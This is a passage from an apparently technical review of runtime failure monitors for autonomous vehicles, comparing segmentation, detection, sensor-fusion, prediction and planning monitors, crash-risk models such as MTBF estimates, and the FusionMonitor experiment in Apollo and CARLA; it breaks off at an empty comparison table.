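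The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.673 to 0.761 on Cityscapes and from 0.553 to 0.606 on DAVID. About half of the Cityscapes gain came from using video, since a version with a separate encoder reached 0.715. The rest came from sharing the encoder with the segmentation network.

The average also includes losses for some classes. On Cityscapes, the score improved for cars (0.475 to 0.575) and slightly for pedestrians, but fell for bicycles (0.931 to 0.853) and motorcycles (0.859 to 0.687). A car that relied on the video monitor might therefore get worse warnings about cyclists and motorcyclists, who are among the most vulnerable people on the road.

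Kuhn also tried to predict errors before they happened. Another network takes the last four predicted error maps and predicts the map up to five frames (0.5 seconds) ahead. The baseline reused the current map. At 0.5 seconds, the forecast scored 0.644 on DAVID, compared with 0.530 for the baseline, and 0.715 on a small set of real motorway videos, compared with 0.623.

In that time, a car at 40 km/h travels less than six metres, and a human needs far longer to take over. The car's own software might use the time, for example to rely less on the camera. Some of the forecasts' success may come simply from cleaning up a poor error map, since on DAVID the same kind of network also raised the score for the current frame, from 0.606 to 0.758. It gave no such improvement on the motorway videos.

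### Segmentation monitors in 2026

More recent work examines whether a better failure score leads to better decisions. *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests three segmentation networks on Cityscapes and on ACDC, which contains fog, rain, snow and night scenes. Its monitors predict failure for whole regions, meaning connected patches of one predicted class. A region counts as a failure only if it overlaps no true region of that class, so a badly outlined pedestrian still counts as a success.

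They started with a simple statistical model that estimates each region's failure probability from its size, shape and class scores, then tested MetaSeg, an established method that uses similar information in a different way. With one of the networks on Cityscapes, MetaSeg ranked failures slightly better, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.842 against 0.838. But when each monitor rejected the worst 10% of regions in every image, 24.7% of the regions MetaSeg kept were failures, against 24.5% for the simple model.

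The difference is tiny, but Kang and colleagues found no clear advantage for MetaSeg over the simple model's probabilities across the whole study. MetaSeg beat another method in all twelve comparisons, but that method rejected the regions whose failure probability was closest to 50%, so it could keep a region that was 99% likely to be wrong. Beating it is weak evidence that a new monitor is worth adding.

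### Objects that the detector misses

Missed objects are harder to flag than mislabelled pixels because the detector produces no box for them, and so no score that could be low. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares the inner features of a camera-based detector with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. A trained model converts each set of features into a vector of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two vectors. A wide angle means the detector has probably missed a person.

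In everyday photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people. In the photographs that the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5%, with a false positive rate of 5%. This gain depends on rejecting images, but a moving car still has to act when its current image is unreliable. The monitor's advantage over other monitors was also much smaller on unfamiliar kinds of images. In bad weather, the detector found 71.4% of the people in images the monitor accepted, compared with 68.3% in those accepted by the best of the older methods listed.

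Results on driving data are less encouraging. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitored CenterPoint, a network that finds objects in lidar scans. A scan counted as a failure if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. The monitor summarises the detector's internal values with simple statistics, such as their average and maximum, and looks for patterns over four scans covering 1.5 seconds.

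The monitor's area under the ROC curve was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used a single scan. To catch 95% of the misses, the monitor also had to flag 76% of the scans without a miss. To catch 80%, it had to flag half of the scans without a miss. Since about 15% of the test scans contained a miss, only around 22% of the warnings at the 80% setting would be correct, not much better than the 15% expected from picking scans at random.

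The detector's own confidence did worse than guessing, with an area under the curve of 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because busy scenes contain more objects to miss but also more easy ones to detect, which raise the highest score in the scan. A related version of the monitor predicted misses 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as it detected current ones (0.687 against 0.692). This could mean that the monitor can predict new misses, or only that the detector keeps missing the same object from one scan to the next.

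### Contradictions between sensors

A car with several sensors can also check whether their detections agree. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) applies this check to Apollo, whose camera, lidar and radar each produce a list of obstacles, which a fusion module then merges.

The monitor compares pairs of lists within the area that both sensors cover. One test fails if the lists contain different numbers of obstacles, another if matching obstacles are at least 2.5 metres apart, and a third if their classes differ. With six pairs, that makes 18 tests.

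A failed test shows that at least one of the two lists is wrong, but not which one. Suppose radar and lidar both detect an obstacle that the camera does not. The two tests that involve the camera fail, while the one between radar and lidar passes. A single camera error would explain all three results. Otherwise, radar and lidar must both have falsely detected the same obstacle.

The simplest version of the monitor searches for the smallest set of faults that explains the failed tests. Another version uses a factor graph, a model that links possible faults to test results and learns from recorded examples how likely each combination is. This version can then classify a failed test as a false alarm.

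*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) describes why identifying the faulty sensor matters when only the radar detects an obstacle. The fusion module may follow the camera's output and delete the obstacle, so it never reaches the planner. A monitor that identifies the camera as faulty can restore the obstacle, and a later step can then estimate how much risk it poses to the planned path.

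In simulated scenes, the factor graph correctly classified 93.3% of possible faults as present or absent. This is less impressive than it looks because most possible faults are absent at any given moment. Its precision was 85% and its recall was 67%, so it missed a third of the actual faults. A simple rule that raised the alarm after any failed test was better at detecting whether anything was wrong, with an accuracy of 89% against the factor graph's 77%. The factor graph is more useful for working out which sensor or module to distrust.

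In another simulation, the radar detected a deer crossing the road but the camera did not, and the monitor raised the alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needed about 1.4 seconds to stop. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the monitor gave an average warning of 7.54 seconds and raised no false alarms. The contradiction between the sensors was enough to trigger the alarm, so the monitor didn't need to learn what a deer looks like.

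But the alarm also stopped briefly when the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, where both the lidar and the camera missed it. Their lists of detected objects matched, so every test passed. The monitor has the same limitation with the pedestrian behind the van. It can flag a fault if the lidar detects her shoulder and the camera misses her, but not if she is completely hidden, because then no sensor detects her and there is no mismatch to find.

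### Road users who don't do what the car predicted

Even when the car detects the pedestrian, it can wrongly predict what she will do. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) built a monitor that detects such errors but ignores harmless ones, described in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*. For example, if the car expects her to wait and she walks away from the road, the prediction is wrong but the car doesn't need to respond.

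The monitor uses the planner's cost function, which gives a higher number to a worse situation, such as the car being close to another road user. The prediction module produces many possible futures for each road user, and the monitor calculates the cost of each one. It then calculates the cost of what actually happens and raises an alarm if that cost is at least as high as nearly all of the predicted ones.

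The rule has two settings: the number of sampled futures, *M*, and the number of them, *n*, that may cost more than the observed situation. Suppose an observed cost is truly abnormal if it falls in the worst share *p* of all the costs the prediction module considers possible. The false positive rate is then at most

Σ C(*M*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*M* − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *n*,

where C(*M*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* futures out of *M*. Take *p* = 5% and an alarm that sounds only when the observed cost is at least as high as every sampled one, so *n* = 0. The bound becomes 0.95^*M*, which drops below 5% with 59 samples. An engineer can therefore limit false alarms without any recorded failures. The catch is that the bounds on false alarms and missed failures always add up to 1, so a strong guarantee on one leaves almost none on the other.

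The monitor performed much better in practice than its bounds guarantee. The researchers labelled 2,568 short periods of driving by hand, of which 3.5% contained a harmful wrong prediction. The monitor's area under the ROC curve was 0.946, compared with 0.693 for a method that flagged any movement the prediction module had considered unlikely. At its best setting, the monitor missed 7.9% of the harmful errors and had a false positive rate of 8.4%.

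Because harmful errors were rare, fewer than 30% of the alarms would be correct even at the best setting. The guarantee also covers something slightly different from danger, so when Farid and colleagues used the formula to keep missed failures below 5%, the monitor still missed 13.9% of the cases that people had labelled harmful. The monitor's best setting treated roughly the worst 35% of predicted costs as abnormal, rather than the worst 5%.

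This monitor detects a wrong prediction only after the road user has started to deviate from it, so the warning may come late. It also can't help if the detector has missed the road user, because then there is no prediction to check.

### Plans that lead nowhere

A plan can be free of collisions and still fail, for instance by leading the car into a closed area. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each high-level command, such as a lane change, before the car carries it out. The monitor simulates the next few steps to verify that the car keeps a safe distance from other vehicles and the edge of the road, and that it can still pass all required checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal on the remaining fuel. If any simulated step breaks a condition, the monitor rejects the command, and the car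 slows down and stays in its lane.

The monitor was tested in a driving simulator by inserting faulty commands. Some commands skipped a checkpoint, some led towards a restricted area, and others wasted so much time or fuel that the trip could no longer succeed. Each method was tested in 108 runs. Without a monitor, 44% of the trips succeeded, compared with 73% with this monitor. It detected infeasible trips at a rate of 0.59. Monitors that checked only for immediate driving dangers detected none of these faults.

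The success rate rose from 52% when the monitor simulated one step ahead to 72% when it simulated four, but additional steps barely increased it. On trips without inserted faults, the four-step version rejected 8% of good commands.

In all 30 failed trips that the researchers analysed, the car had switched to its cautious fallback but still did not recover. Detection was late or absent in only nine, so a better monitor alone would not have prevented most of these failures. The test also used the kinds of faults that the monitor was designed to check for, and missing a checkpoint does not necessarily endanger anyone.

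In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) studied VAD, an end-to-end network that plans a path from camera images. They counted a plan as a failure if its average displacement error, the usual measure of distance from the recorded path, exceeded two metres. A monitor that used the network's internal values predicted failures with an area under the ROC curve of 0.868. One that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924, and adding the internal values did not clearly improve this result.

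This comparison favours the second monitor because the error is calculated from the same path that the monitor receives. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with other definitions of failure, such as touching the edge of the road. The internal values still added no clear benefit. This result is consistent with Kuhn's whole-car monitor, which predicted disengagements from planned paths without access to the planner.

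The same question applies to the lidar monitor. Yatbaz and colleagues showed that the detector's internal values are more informative than its highest confidence score, a very weak baseline. They did not compare a monitor that uses these values with one trained on the full list of detected objects, which might work just as well.

### What the monitors output

These monitors assess different things and define failure differently, so even those that output a number between 0 and 1 estimate the probabilities of different events.

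| Monitor | Output | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, segmentation | A score for every pixel | The pixel has the wrong class |
| Kang and colleagues | A probability for every region | The region overlaps no true region of its class |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | A score for every image | The detector has missed a person |
| Yatbaz and colleagues | A score for every lidar scan | The detector has missed a road user ahead |
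| Antonante and colleagues, 2022 | A list of faults | Particular sensors or modules are wrong |
| Farid and colleagues | An alarm and the road user responsible | The situation is worse than predicted |
| Tsai and Hariri | Acceptance or rejection of a command | The command will break a safety or trip condition |
| Advani and colleagues | A score for every planned path | The path exceeds the error limit |

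Turning each output into a single "module has failed" probability would not solve the problem. Kuhn's segmentation network classifies 94% of pixels correctly, which leaves about 120,000 wrong pixels in a high-definition image of two million pixels. The probability that segmentation has failed somewhere in the image is therefore close to 100% in every frame, including frames where the car is driving well.

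## When does a module's error become a driving failure?

Suppose a car's detector misses two vehicles. One is stopped in the lane ahead, and the planned path runs into it. The other has left the junction and is driving away, so the planned path is safe whether or not the detector finds it. A monitor that checks only the detector would treat the two errors alike.

To tell them apart, an engineer needs the conditional probability *P*(system failure | module failure), the share of a module's failures that make the whole car fail. An average for the whole module helps little. For example, Kuhn's segmentation network mislabels some pixels in almost every frame, so its average is just the ordinary rate of system failures. A useful estimate must depend on the particular error and on what the car is about to do.

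### Comparing two versions of a scene

In 2023, Antonante and colleagues developed a method that makes this estimate while the car is driving, by comparing the scene the car perceives with a corrected version of it.

The method starts from a detected fault, such as a contradiction between camera and radar. If the camera seems to be at fault, the method puts the obstacle that the radar detected back into the scene. Radar may give the obstacle's position and speed but not whether it is a car or a pedestrian, so there can be several plausible alternatives, each with its own probability.

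A prediction network then samples 1,000 possible futures for each version of the scene, assuming that the car follows its current plan. A cost function scores the danger of each future, as in Farid and colleagues' monitor. One such function uses the time until the car would hit another road user if both kept their speed and direction. The cost is 0 if that time is three seconds or more, and rises to 1 as the time falls to zero.

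Let *A* be the cost in the perceived scene, *B* the cost in the alternative scene and *θ* the highest cost the car should tolerate. The relative scenario risk is

Pr(*B* > *θ* | *A* ≤ *θ*),

which is the probability that the alternative scene is too dangerous, given that the perceived scene is not.

The tolerated cost *θ* varies with the scene because it is the cost that a chosen share *p* (for example, 99%) of the perceived futures do not exceed. Danger that the car has already perceived therefore raises *θ* and doesn't trigger the alarm. Suppose the car detects a vehicle cutting in sharply but underestimates the speed of a distant cyclist. The situation is dangerous, but the error adds almost nothing to the danger, so the relative risk stays low.

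On the street with the delivery van, the camera might miss the pedestrian while the lidar detects her shoulder. In the perceived scene, the road beside the van is empty and nearly every future carries little risk. In the alternative scene, she is about to step out in front of the car, which is still doing 40 km/h.

### Why the calculation needs a copula

*A* and *B* are not independent, because most of the scene is the same in both versions. If the car ahead brakes hard in one, it probably does so in the other. But the method samples the two sets of futures separately, so it never produces a matching pair of costs. It can estimate how often each cost stays within *θ*, but not how often both do.

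A copula is a function that combines separate probabilities into a joint one. Here *C*(*p*, *v*) is the probability that both costs stay within *θ*, where *p* is the share of perceived futures that do and *v* is the share of alternative futures that do. The relative scenario risk is then

1 − *C*(*p*, *v*) / *p*.

A result called Sklar's theorem guarantees that a suitable copula exists, but nobody knows which one applies to a given scene. Antonante and colleagues don't try to fit one. They use limits that hold for every copula:

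max(*p* + *v* − 1, 0) ≤ *C*(*p*, *v*) ≤ min(*p*, *v*).

If *p* is 0.99 and only 5% of the alternative futures are tolerable, *C* must lie between 0.04 and 0.05, so the relative risk is between about 95% and 96%. The alarm sounds when the lower end of that range exceeds the chosen threshold of 90%.

At this setting, the dependence between the scenes hardly matters, because the condition *A* ≤ *θ* excludes only 1% of the perceived futures. The rule is nearly the same as checking whether 90% of the alternative futures exceed *θ*.

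The method also allows for sampling error. With 1,000 samples and 90% confidence, the margin is about 3.9 percentage points, wider than the 1% of perceived futures above *θ*. The formula as written therefore cannot trigger an alarm without about 15,000 samples. The published results for *p* = 0.99 probably come from a slightly different calculation, which the mathematical guarantee does not cover.

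### A test with 100 faults

Antonante and colleagues built 100 scenarios from nuPlan, a public dataset of recorded drives that comes with a simulator, and inserted at least one perception fault into each. The faults included missed vehicles, obstacles that did not exist, wrong speeds and misread traffic lights. The car crashed in 24 of the 100 scenarios.

The best version of the method predicted 22 of the 24 crashes (92% recall) and raised five false alarms (81% precision). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, was 0.86. The first alarm came an average of 4.72 seconds before the crash, with a median of 3.03 seconds.

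The best competing method, which used the predicted probability of a collision, had an F1 score of 0.43. Another method, based on the assumption that the car and other road users might actively steer into each other, caught 96% of the crashes but raised an alarm in more than 90 of the 100 scenarios.

A fault led to a crash in 24% of the scenarios overall, in 81% of those where the method raised an alarm, and in 3% of those where it did not. The method therefore separated harmful faults from harmless ones well. The 24% is weak evidence about real roads, because the researchers designed the scenarios by hand.

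The test was also easier than real driving. The researchers made the alternative scenes from the simulator's true positions and speeds plus a little noise, as if an earlier monitor had already identified every fault correctly. The same group's factor graph for identifying faults missed a third of them. A missed fault or a completely hidden pedestrian produces no alternative scene, so the method can't estimate the risk. Some planners allow for road users who might be hidden, and the method could add them to its alternative scenes, but this test didn't.

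### How often do errors cause crashes?

A more direct way to measure how a module's errors affect driving is to corrupt its output in a simulator and let the car drive on. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) selected 100 scenarios that a driving system called Pylot normally completed safely. They then resized or shifted the detector's bounding boxes, or moved the points of the predicted or planned paths. They ran each test three times, and the table shows the average share of runs that failed.

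| Module with added errors | Small errors | Medium errors | Large errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perception | 3% (boxes changed by up to 10%) | 6% (20%) | 19% (50%) |
| Prediction | 1% (points moved by up to 0.1 m) | 17% (0.5 m) | 45% (1 m) |
| Planning | 3% (points moved by up to 0.1 m) | 15% (0.2 m) | 31% (0.5 m) |

Most errors did not make the car fail, even at the highest setting. The rows are hard to compare because a 50% change to a box is not equivalent to a one-metre change to a path. But half-metre errors caused failures in 31% of runs when they affected the car's own plan, and in 17% when they affected the predicted paths of other road users. A planner can keep its distance from a vehicle whose path is badly predicted, but the car follows a bad plan directly.

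The perception figures probably understate the danger, since Wang and colleagues changed the detector's boxes but did not delete any. They also found that one error rate per module can't describe every crash. Two existing search tools produced failures in the same driving system, and the researchers could not assign 47 of the first tool's 98 failures or 190 of the second's 265 to a single module, typically because several modules had made errors.

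Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) did include missed vehicles in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*. Their simulated car had to cross a road without traffic lights while five vehicles with right of way approached from the side. They ran this scene 18,356 times and corrupted the control software's information about the other vehicles in 9,661 of the runs.

Missed vehicles, blind regions, phantom vehicles, rotated positions and delays of about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds all significantly increased the odds of a crash. Another error multiplied every vehicle's distance from the junction by the same random factor, between zero and two. This reduced the car's safety margin but did not significantly increase crashes, although an ordinary accuracy measure would count many of those positions as badly wrong. The result comes from one junction and one control method, so distance errors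 may still cause crashes in other settings.

### Good scores before a crash

Perception errors that look harmless can also cause a crash. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for such errors with two planners in five simulated scenarios. They first hid a vehicle for a whole run to see whether this caused a crash, then found a shorter gap in the vehicle's detection that still caused one. Next, they made random changes and kept those that improved the detection score without preventing the crash.

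In one left turn, the car crashed even though the detector missed a vehicle only once in 390 opportunities. The detected positions were off by an average of six centimetres and the directions by about two degrees. On the nuScenes detection score, a standard measure that combines missed objects with errors in their boxes, this sequence scored 0.98 out of 1. Most of the harmful sequences scored higher than 99% of a leading detector's results on real scenes.

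Such sequences may be very rare. Small random changes often prevented the crash, and before the search, 100 random samples of the detector's typical errors had caused no crash in any scenario. The experiment shows that a high score does not prove safety, but Sadeghi and colleagues could not estimate how often harmful sequences would occur on a road.

Average accuracy also doesn't measure how errors are spread over time. In *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) ran Apollo behind a simulated vehicle approaching a red light and randomly removed that vehicle from the detector's output. More frequent detection reduced crashes only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the longest gap in detection mattered much more.

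For example, a detector that misses every tenth frame and one that misses a full second in every ten both have a detection rate of 90%. After a single missed frame, a new detection soon corrects the plan, but during a missed second, a car at 40 km/h travels 11 metres while its planner has no information about the vehicle ahead.

Short errors can still be dangerous when a pedestrian is crossing the road. In another test, Apollo detected the pedestrian in every frame, but sometimes lost track of her and treated the next detection as a new object. When this happened about half the time, the software could not estimate her speed, so it didn't predict that she would enter the car's path, and the car did not brake. Piazzoni and colleagues compare this with the fatal crash of an experimental self-driving car in March 2018.

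They also found a case in which better perception would not have helped. Apollo failed to respond safely to a pedestrian standing in the road even when it received her exact position, which points to a weakness in its planning.

Newer accuracy measures are designed to reflect how dangerous an error is. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) gives the example of two predicted boxes for a truck that overlap equally well with the true box. One places the truck farther away than it is, which is more dangerous because the car may brake too late. When the researchers added a measure that penalises this error to the nuScenes score, the combined score correlated strongly with the collision rate in simulation.

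*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead proposes scoring each error by the effort needed to avoid a collision. *EPSM* (2025) combines the risks from errors in object and lane detection. In a data set of simulated accidents, it identified dangerous errors that precision and recall had missed. Both measures compare the detector's output with the true scene, so they can help an engineer choose a safer detector, but they can't be calculated in a moving car, where the true scene is unknown.

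### A failure between two modules

A car can also crash when neither perception nor planning fails badly. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, found such a case in openpilot, Comma AI's open-source driver-assistance system. They simulated a motorway with five other vehicles and varied the weather and traffic behaviour. They counted a run as a failure if the car came within 0.1 seconds of a collision. This happened about once in 10,000 ten-second runs, or once in 1,250 miles.

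In one of the crashes, direct sunlight blinds the camera. The perception module correctly outputs a high uncertainty about the position of the vehicle ahead, but its best estimate now places that vehicle farther away than it is. The planner calculates a path that would be safe if the estimate were right, but makes too little allowance for the uncertainty, and the car accelerates into the vehicle ahead.

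Norden and colleagues conclude that neither module failed catastrophically and that testing each one separately would not have found the problem. The perception module could get credit for its high uncertainty in such a test, and testing the planner with accurate positions would not show how it handles uncertain ones.

Perception did fail by a strict measure, because the estimated position was wrong. But the same error could have been harmless with a planner that slowed down when the estimate of the vehicle ahead became uncertain. The probability of a crash given a perception error therefore depends on both modules, and updating the planner can change it even if the detector stays the same.

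The simulation left out both the radar that most cars with openpilot used at the time and the system that checks whether the driver is paying attention. A real car with them might have avoided some of these crashes, so failures may be less frequent in real driving than the estimated one in 1,250 miles.

### From perception errors to crashes per hour

An engineer who sets a safety target for a whole fleet needs to know how many perception errors the cars can afford. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, calculate this by multiplying the rate of errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error would cause a crash:

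*λ* = *λ*(over) × *p*(over) + *λ*(under) × *p*(under)

Here *λ* is the number of crashes per hour, so the average time between crashes is 1/*λ*. "Over" refers to errors that overstate the danger, such as a phantom obstacle that makes the car brake in front of close traffic, and "under" to errors that understate it, such as a missed vehicle.

Their main example considers only missed vehicles on a motorway. They count a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead is braking, or if the car is catching up with it and would hit it within five seconds. They use 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways to estimate how common such situations are.

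| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in dangerous situations |
|---|---:|---:|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% |

Multiplying the two percentages in each row and adding the results gives 19.9%, so about one in five severe misses (those that could cause serious injury) would lead to a crash. If the target is one serious crash per million hours, the car can have at most one severe miss in about 200,000 hours. For comparison, Oboril and colleagues estimate that human drivers on German motorways have one serious crash in about 130,000 hours.

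The model was also applied to a lidar detector from academic research, which had three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total, in 1.4 hours of recordings. The model counts each frame of a miss as a new error, so it predicts a crash about every 25 minutes. If each miss counted only once, the same calculation would give a crash every 2.4 hours.

Neither figure is a realistic forecast for a commercial car, which would have several kinds of sensor. The detector's recordings also did not come from motorways, and Oboril and colleagues assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still. But the sixfold difference shows that the result depends strongly on how an error's duration is treated. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge this problem and plan to include duration in a later version.

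The model also assumes that perception errors and dangerous situations are independent, but heavy rain or dense traffic could make both more likely. Suppose severe misses were three times as frequent in dangerous situations as in safe ones, with the same overall error rate. The share of misses that lead to a crash would then rise from 20% to about 43%, and the car would crash more than twice as often as the model predicts.

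The model also assumes that an automated car would drive like the humans in the recordings, though it might keep a larger distance and enter fewer dangerous situations. It excludes planning errors because it assumes that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal safety rules, keeps every plan safe as long as perception is correct.

### When the driving policy can fail too

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, including Oboril and Buerkle, 2025) drops the earlier assumption of perfect planning. Its model includes failures of both perception and the driving policy, meaning planning together with its safety monitors.

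The model describes driving as random movement between eight states. Each state specifies whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is driving faster than 54 km/h, and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. The rates of movement between states come from recordings of human drivers. A hazard can lead to a crash if perception misses it or the driving policy responds badly. The model counts crashes at the higher speed as serious and those at the lower speed as minor.

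Popov and colleagues first allowed only perception to fail. When it overlooked one hazard in 1,000, the probability of a crash within 9,100 hours of driving was about 0.1% for a serious crash and 0.12% for a minor one. They then made perception perfect and gave the driving policy a failure rate of 10⁻⁵. The probabilities rose to 1.2% for a serious crash and just over 2% for a minor one.

The paper describes this difference as two orders of magnitude, but its figures give a factor of about 12 for serious crashes and 17 for minor ones. When both parts could fail, the policy's failure rate after a correct and timely detection again largely determined the result. With that rate fixed at 10⁻⁶, making perception failures ten times as common had almost no visible effect.

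The perception setting is a probability per hazard and the policy setting is a rate over time, so 10⁻³ for one can't be compared with 10⁻⁵ for the other, and the results don't show that planners are generally more dangerous than detectors. The perception-only test also assumes that the car eventually detects every overlooked hazard and cannot crash before it does. The average delay is 0.8 seconds at higher speeds between intersections. A detector that never finds the pedestrian behind the van would be much more dangerous than one that finds the pedestrian late.

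The model includes only one kind of hazard, a need to brake, and only crashes between four-wheeled vehicles. It assumes that all rates stay constant over time. Popov and colleagues chose the policy's failure rates themselves, because such rates may be impossible to measure accurately, and varied them to see how much they mattered. For a particular car, the answer would depend on how often its planner fails after perception has worked correctly.

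## Which approach predicts driving failures better?

In July 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested a monitor that combines features of both approaches. It uses the outputs of individual modules to predict whether the car is about to crash. They ran Baidu's Apollo software in the CARLA driving simulator and gave it simulated sensor data instead of the true positions of other vehicles, so the test included Apollo's perception errors.

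### One crash risk from four modules

The monitor, called FusionMonitor, has a separate small neural network, or encoder, for the output of each of the perception, prediction, planning and control modules. Because the number of road users changes from frame to frame, the perception and prediction encoders process each road user separately and then combine the results, giving more weight to those that training has shown to matter. Each encoder outputs a list of numbers whose length doesn't depend on the amount of traffic.

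Another network joins the four lists into one description of the current frame, *e*(*t*). A network with a memory then combines the last ten descriptions, and a final layer turns the result into a score between 0 and 1:

*s*(*t*) = sigmoid(*f*(*e*(*t* − 9), …, *e*(*t*)))

Here *f* stands for the memory network and the final layer, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The score is the monitor's estimate of the risk that the car will crash within three seconds. The simulator records every crash, so it provides the training labels automatically.

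The test data contain about 59 frames for each three-second period before a crash, so ten frames cover only half a second. Even this short history improves prediction. At intersections, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.645 with one frame to 0.749 with ten, while 20 frames added almost nothing. The monitor needs about 6 milliseconds per prediction on an ordinary processor, much less than Apollo's control cycle of 50 to 100 milliseconds.

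### Results on a motorway and at an intersection

The motorway test has six other vehicles, some of which cut in or brake suddenly. In the intersection test, five vehicles turn or cross in front of the car. Cheng and colleagues varied the vehicles' speeds and timing at random. The car crashed in 25 of the 100 motorway test runs and 92 of the 177 intersection runs.

The study compared FusionMonitor with three other monitors. One calculates the time to collision from the vehicles' current speeds and positions, and another checks whether vehicles keep the safe distances defined by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The third, SelfOracle, flags unfamiliar camera images. The study used safe drives to set each monitor's threshold, with a target false positive rate of 5%.

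| Monitor | Motorway recall | Motorway precision | Intersection recall | Intersection precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Time to collision | 23.1% | 12.9% | 21.6% | 32.5% |
| Safe distances | 31.8% | 15.9% | 26.9% | 37.0% |
| SelfOracle | 30.6% | 16.0% | 52.5% | 49.6% |
| FusionMonitor | 47.0% | 20.4% | 76.3% | 56.3% |

Recall here is the share of unsafe frames, not of crashes, that a monitor flags. FusionMonitor beat the best alternative by 15.2 percentage points on the motorway and 23.8 at the intersection. Its motorway recall varied considerably between three training runs, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points.

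On the motorway, four in five flagged frames were not followed by a crash within three seconds. Some of those warnings may have been early rather than wrong, because this definition counts a warning four seconds before a crash as false. But crashes were far more common in the test than on real roads. If one frame in 1,000 were unsafe, fewer than 1% of flagged frames would be correct at the same recall and false positive rate.

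With a target false positive rate of 1%, FusionMonitor flagged only 17.6% of the unsafe motorway frames and 54.3% of those at the intersection.

FusionMonitor's warnings also came earlier. Among crashes that a monitor caught with at least three consecutive warnings, FusionMonitor's mean lead time was 2.31 seconds on the motorway and 2.48 at the intersection, compared with 1.10 and 1.67 for SelfOracle. That may be enough for automatic braking in a city but not for a passenger to take over. Warnings more than three seconds before a crash did not count, so the test can't show whether FusionMonitor could match the seven seconds Kuhn measured.

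When a single warning was enough, SelfOracle caught 97.3% of the motorway crashes and FusionMonitor caught 81.3%. This is a very easy standard. A monitor that flagged 5% of frames at random would have 59 chances to warn before each crash, and would catch about 95% of crashes (1 − 0.95^59). When Cheng and colleagues required ten warnings in a row, or half a second of continuous alarm, SelfOracle's share fell to 12.0% and FusionMonitor's to 34.7%. FusionMonitor gives steadier warnings, but under this stricter rule it would still miss about two thirds of the motorway crashes.

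### Does the monitor need all four modules?

Cheng and colleagues also trained versions of the monitor with fewer inputs. The table gives each version's F1 score at the 5% setting and its area under the ROC curve.

| Input | Motorway F1 | Motorway area | Intersection F1 | Intersection area |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All four modules | 0.284 | 0.872 | 0.648 | 0.965 |
| Prediction only | 0.269 | 0.786 | 0.634 | 0.960 |
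| Perception only | 0.257 | 0.826 | 0.632 | 0.957 |
| Planning and control | 0.198 | 0.854 | 0.520 | 0.936 |

The full monitor has the best score in every column, but its lead in F1 over the prediction-only version is small. At the 1% setting, prediction alone did better in both situations (0.266 against 0.222 on the motorway and 0.660 against 0.641 at the intersection). These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, so the experiment doesn't show which version is better. Predicted paths may contain much of what the monitor needs from perception, since each path starts where the detector placed the vehicle.

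The version with only planning and control most resembles Kuhn's black-box monitor, because it mostly receives information about the car's own behaviour. It ranked motorway frames almost as well as the full monitor overall, but at the 1% setting its F1 score was only 0.051. This may be because a car that hasn't detected a danger keeps planning and driving normally, so its behaviour gives no strong warning until late.

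More training data helped on the motorway. A search program looked for simulated drives in which the monitor's risk scores were most wrong, either by slightly changing an earlier drive or by trying something entirely new. It retrained the monitor after every ten drives. After 50 drives, motorway recall had risen from 47.0% to 53.9%. With 50 randomly chosen drives it rose to 51.2%, so more than half of the gain came from having more data. At the intersection, the search raised recall by only 1.3 points.

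### What the experiment did not compare

FusionMonitor combines the modules' outputs but doesn't estimate whether each output is wrong. If the detector misses the pedestrian behind the delivery van, she appears in none of the four inputs. The monitor might still react if the detector finds and loses her several times within half a second, but it receives no separate warning that the detector is unreliable. The single-module versions have the same limitation because they also predict crashes rather than module failures.

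The experiment also had no monitor trained on disengagements. FusionMonitor was trained on 33 motorway crashes and 110 intersection crashes, while none of the three alternatives was trained on crashes. Its advantage may therefore come partly from better training labels rather than from access to several modules. A fairer comparison would train Kuhn's classifiers for motion, images and planned paths on the same simulated crashes.

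Cheng and colleagues tested only Apollo, and the test drives were new variations of the same two situations they used for training. Their results are good evidence that module outputs can help predict crashes, but they don't show how the monitor would perform on a different kind of road.

### The trade-offs

The table compares the typical strengths and weaknesses of a whole-car monitor like Kuhn's, a monitor for one module, and a joint monitor like FusionMonitor.

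| | Whole-car monitor | Module monitor | Joint monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
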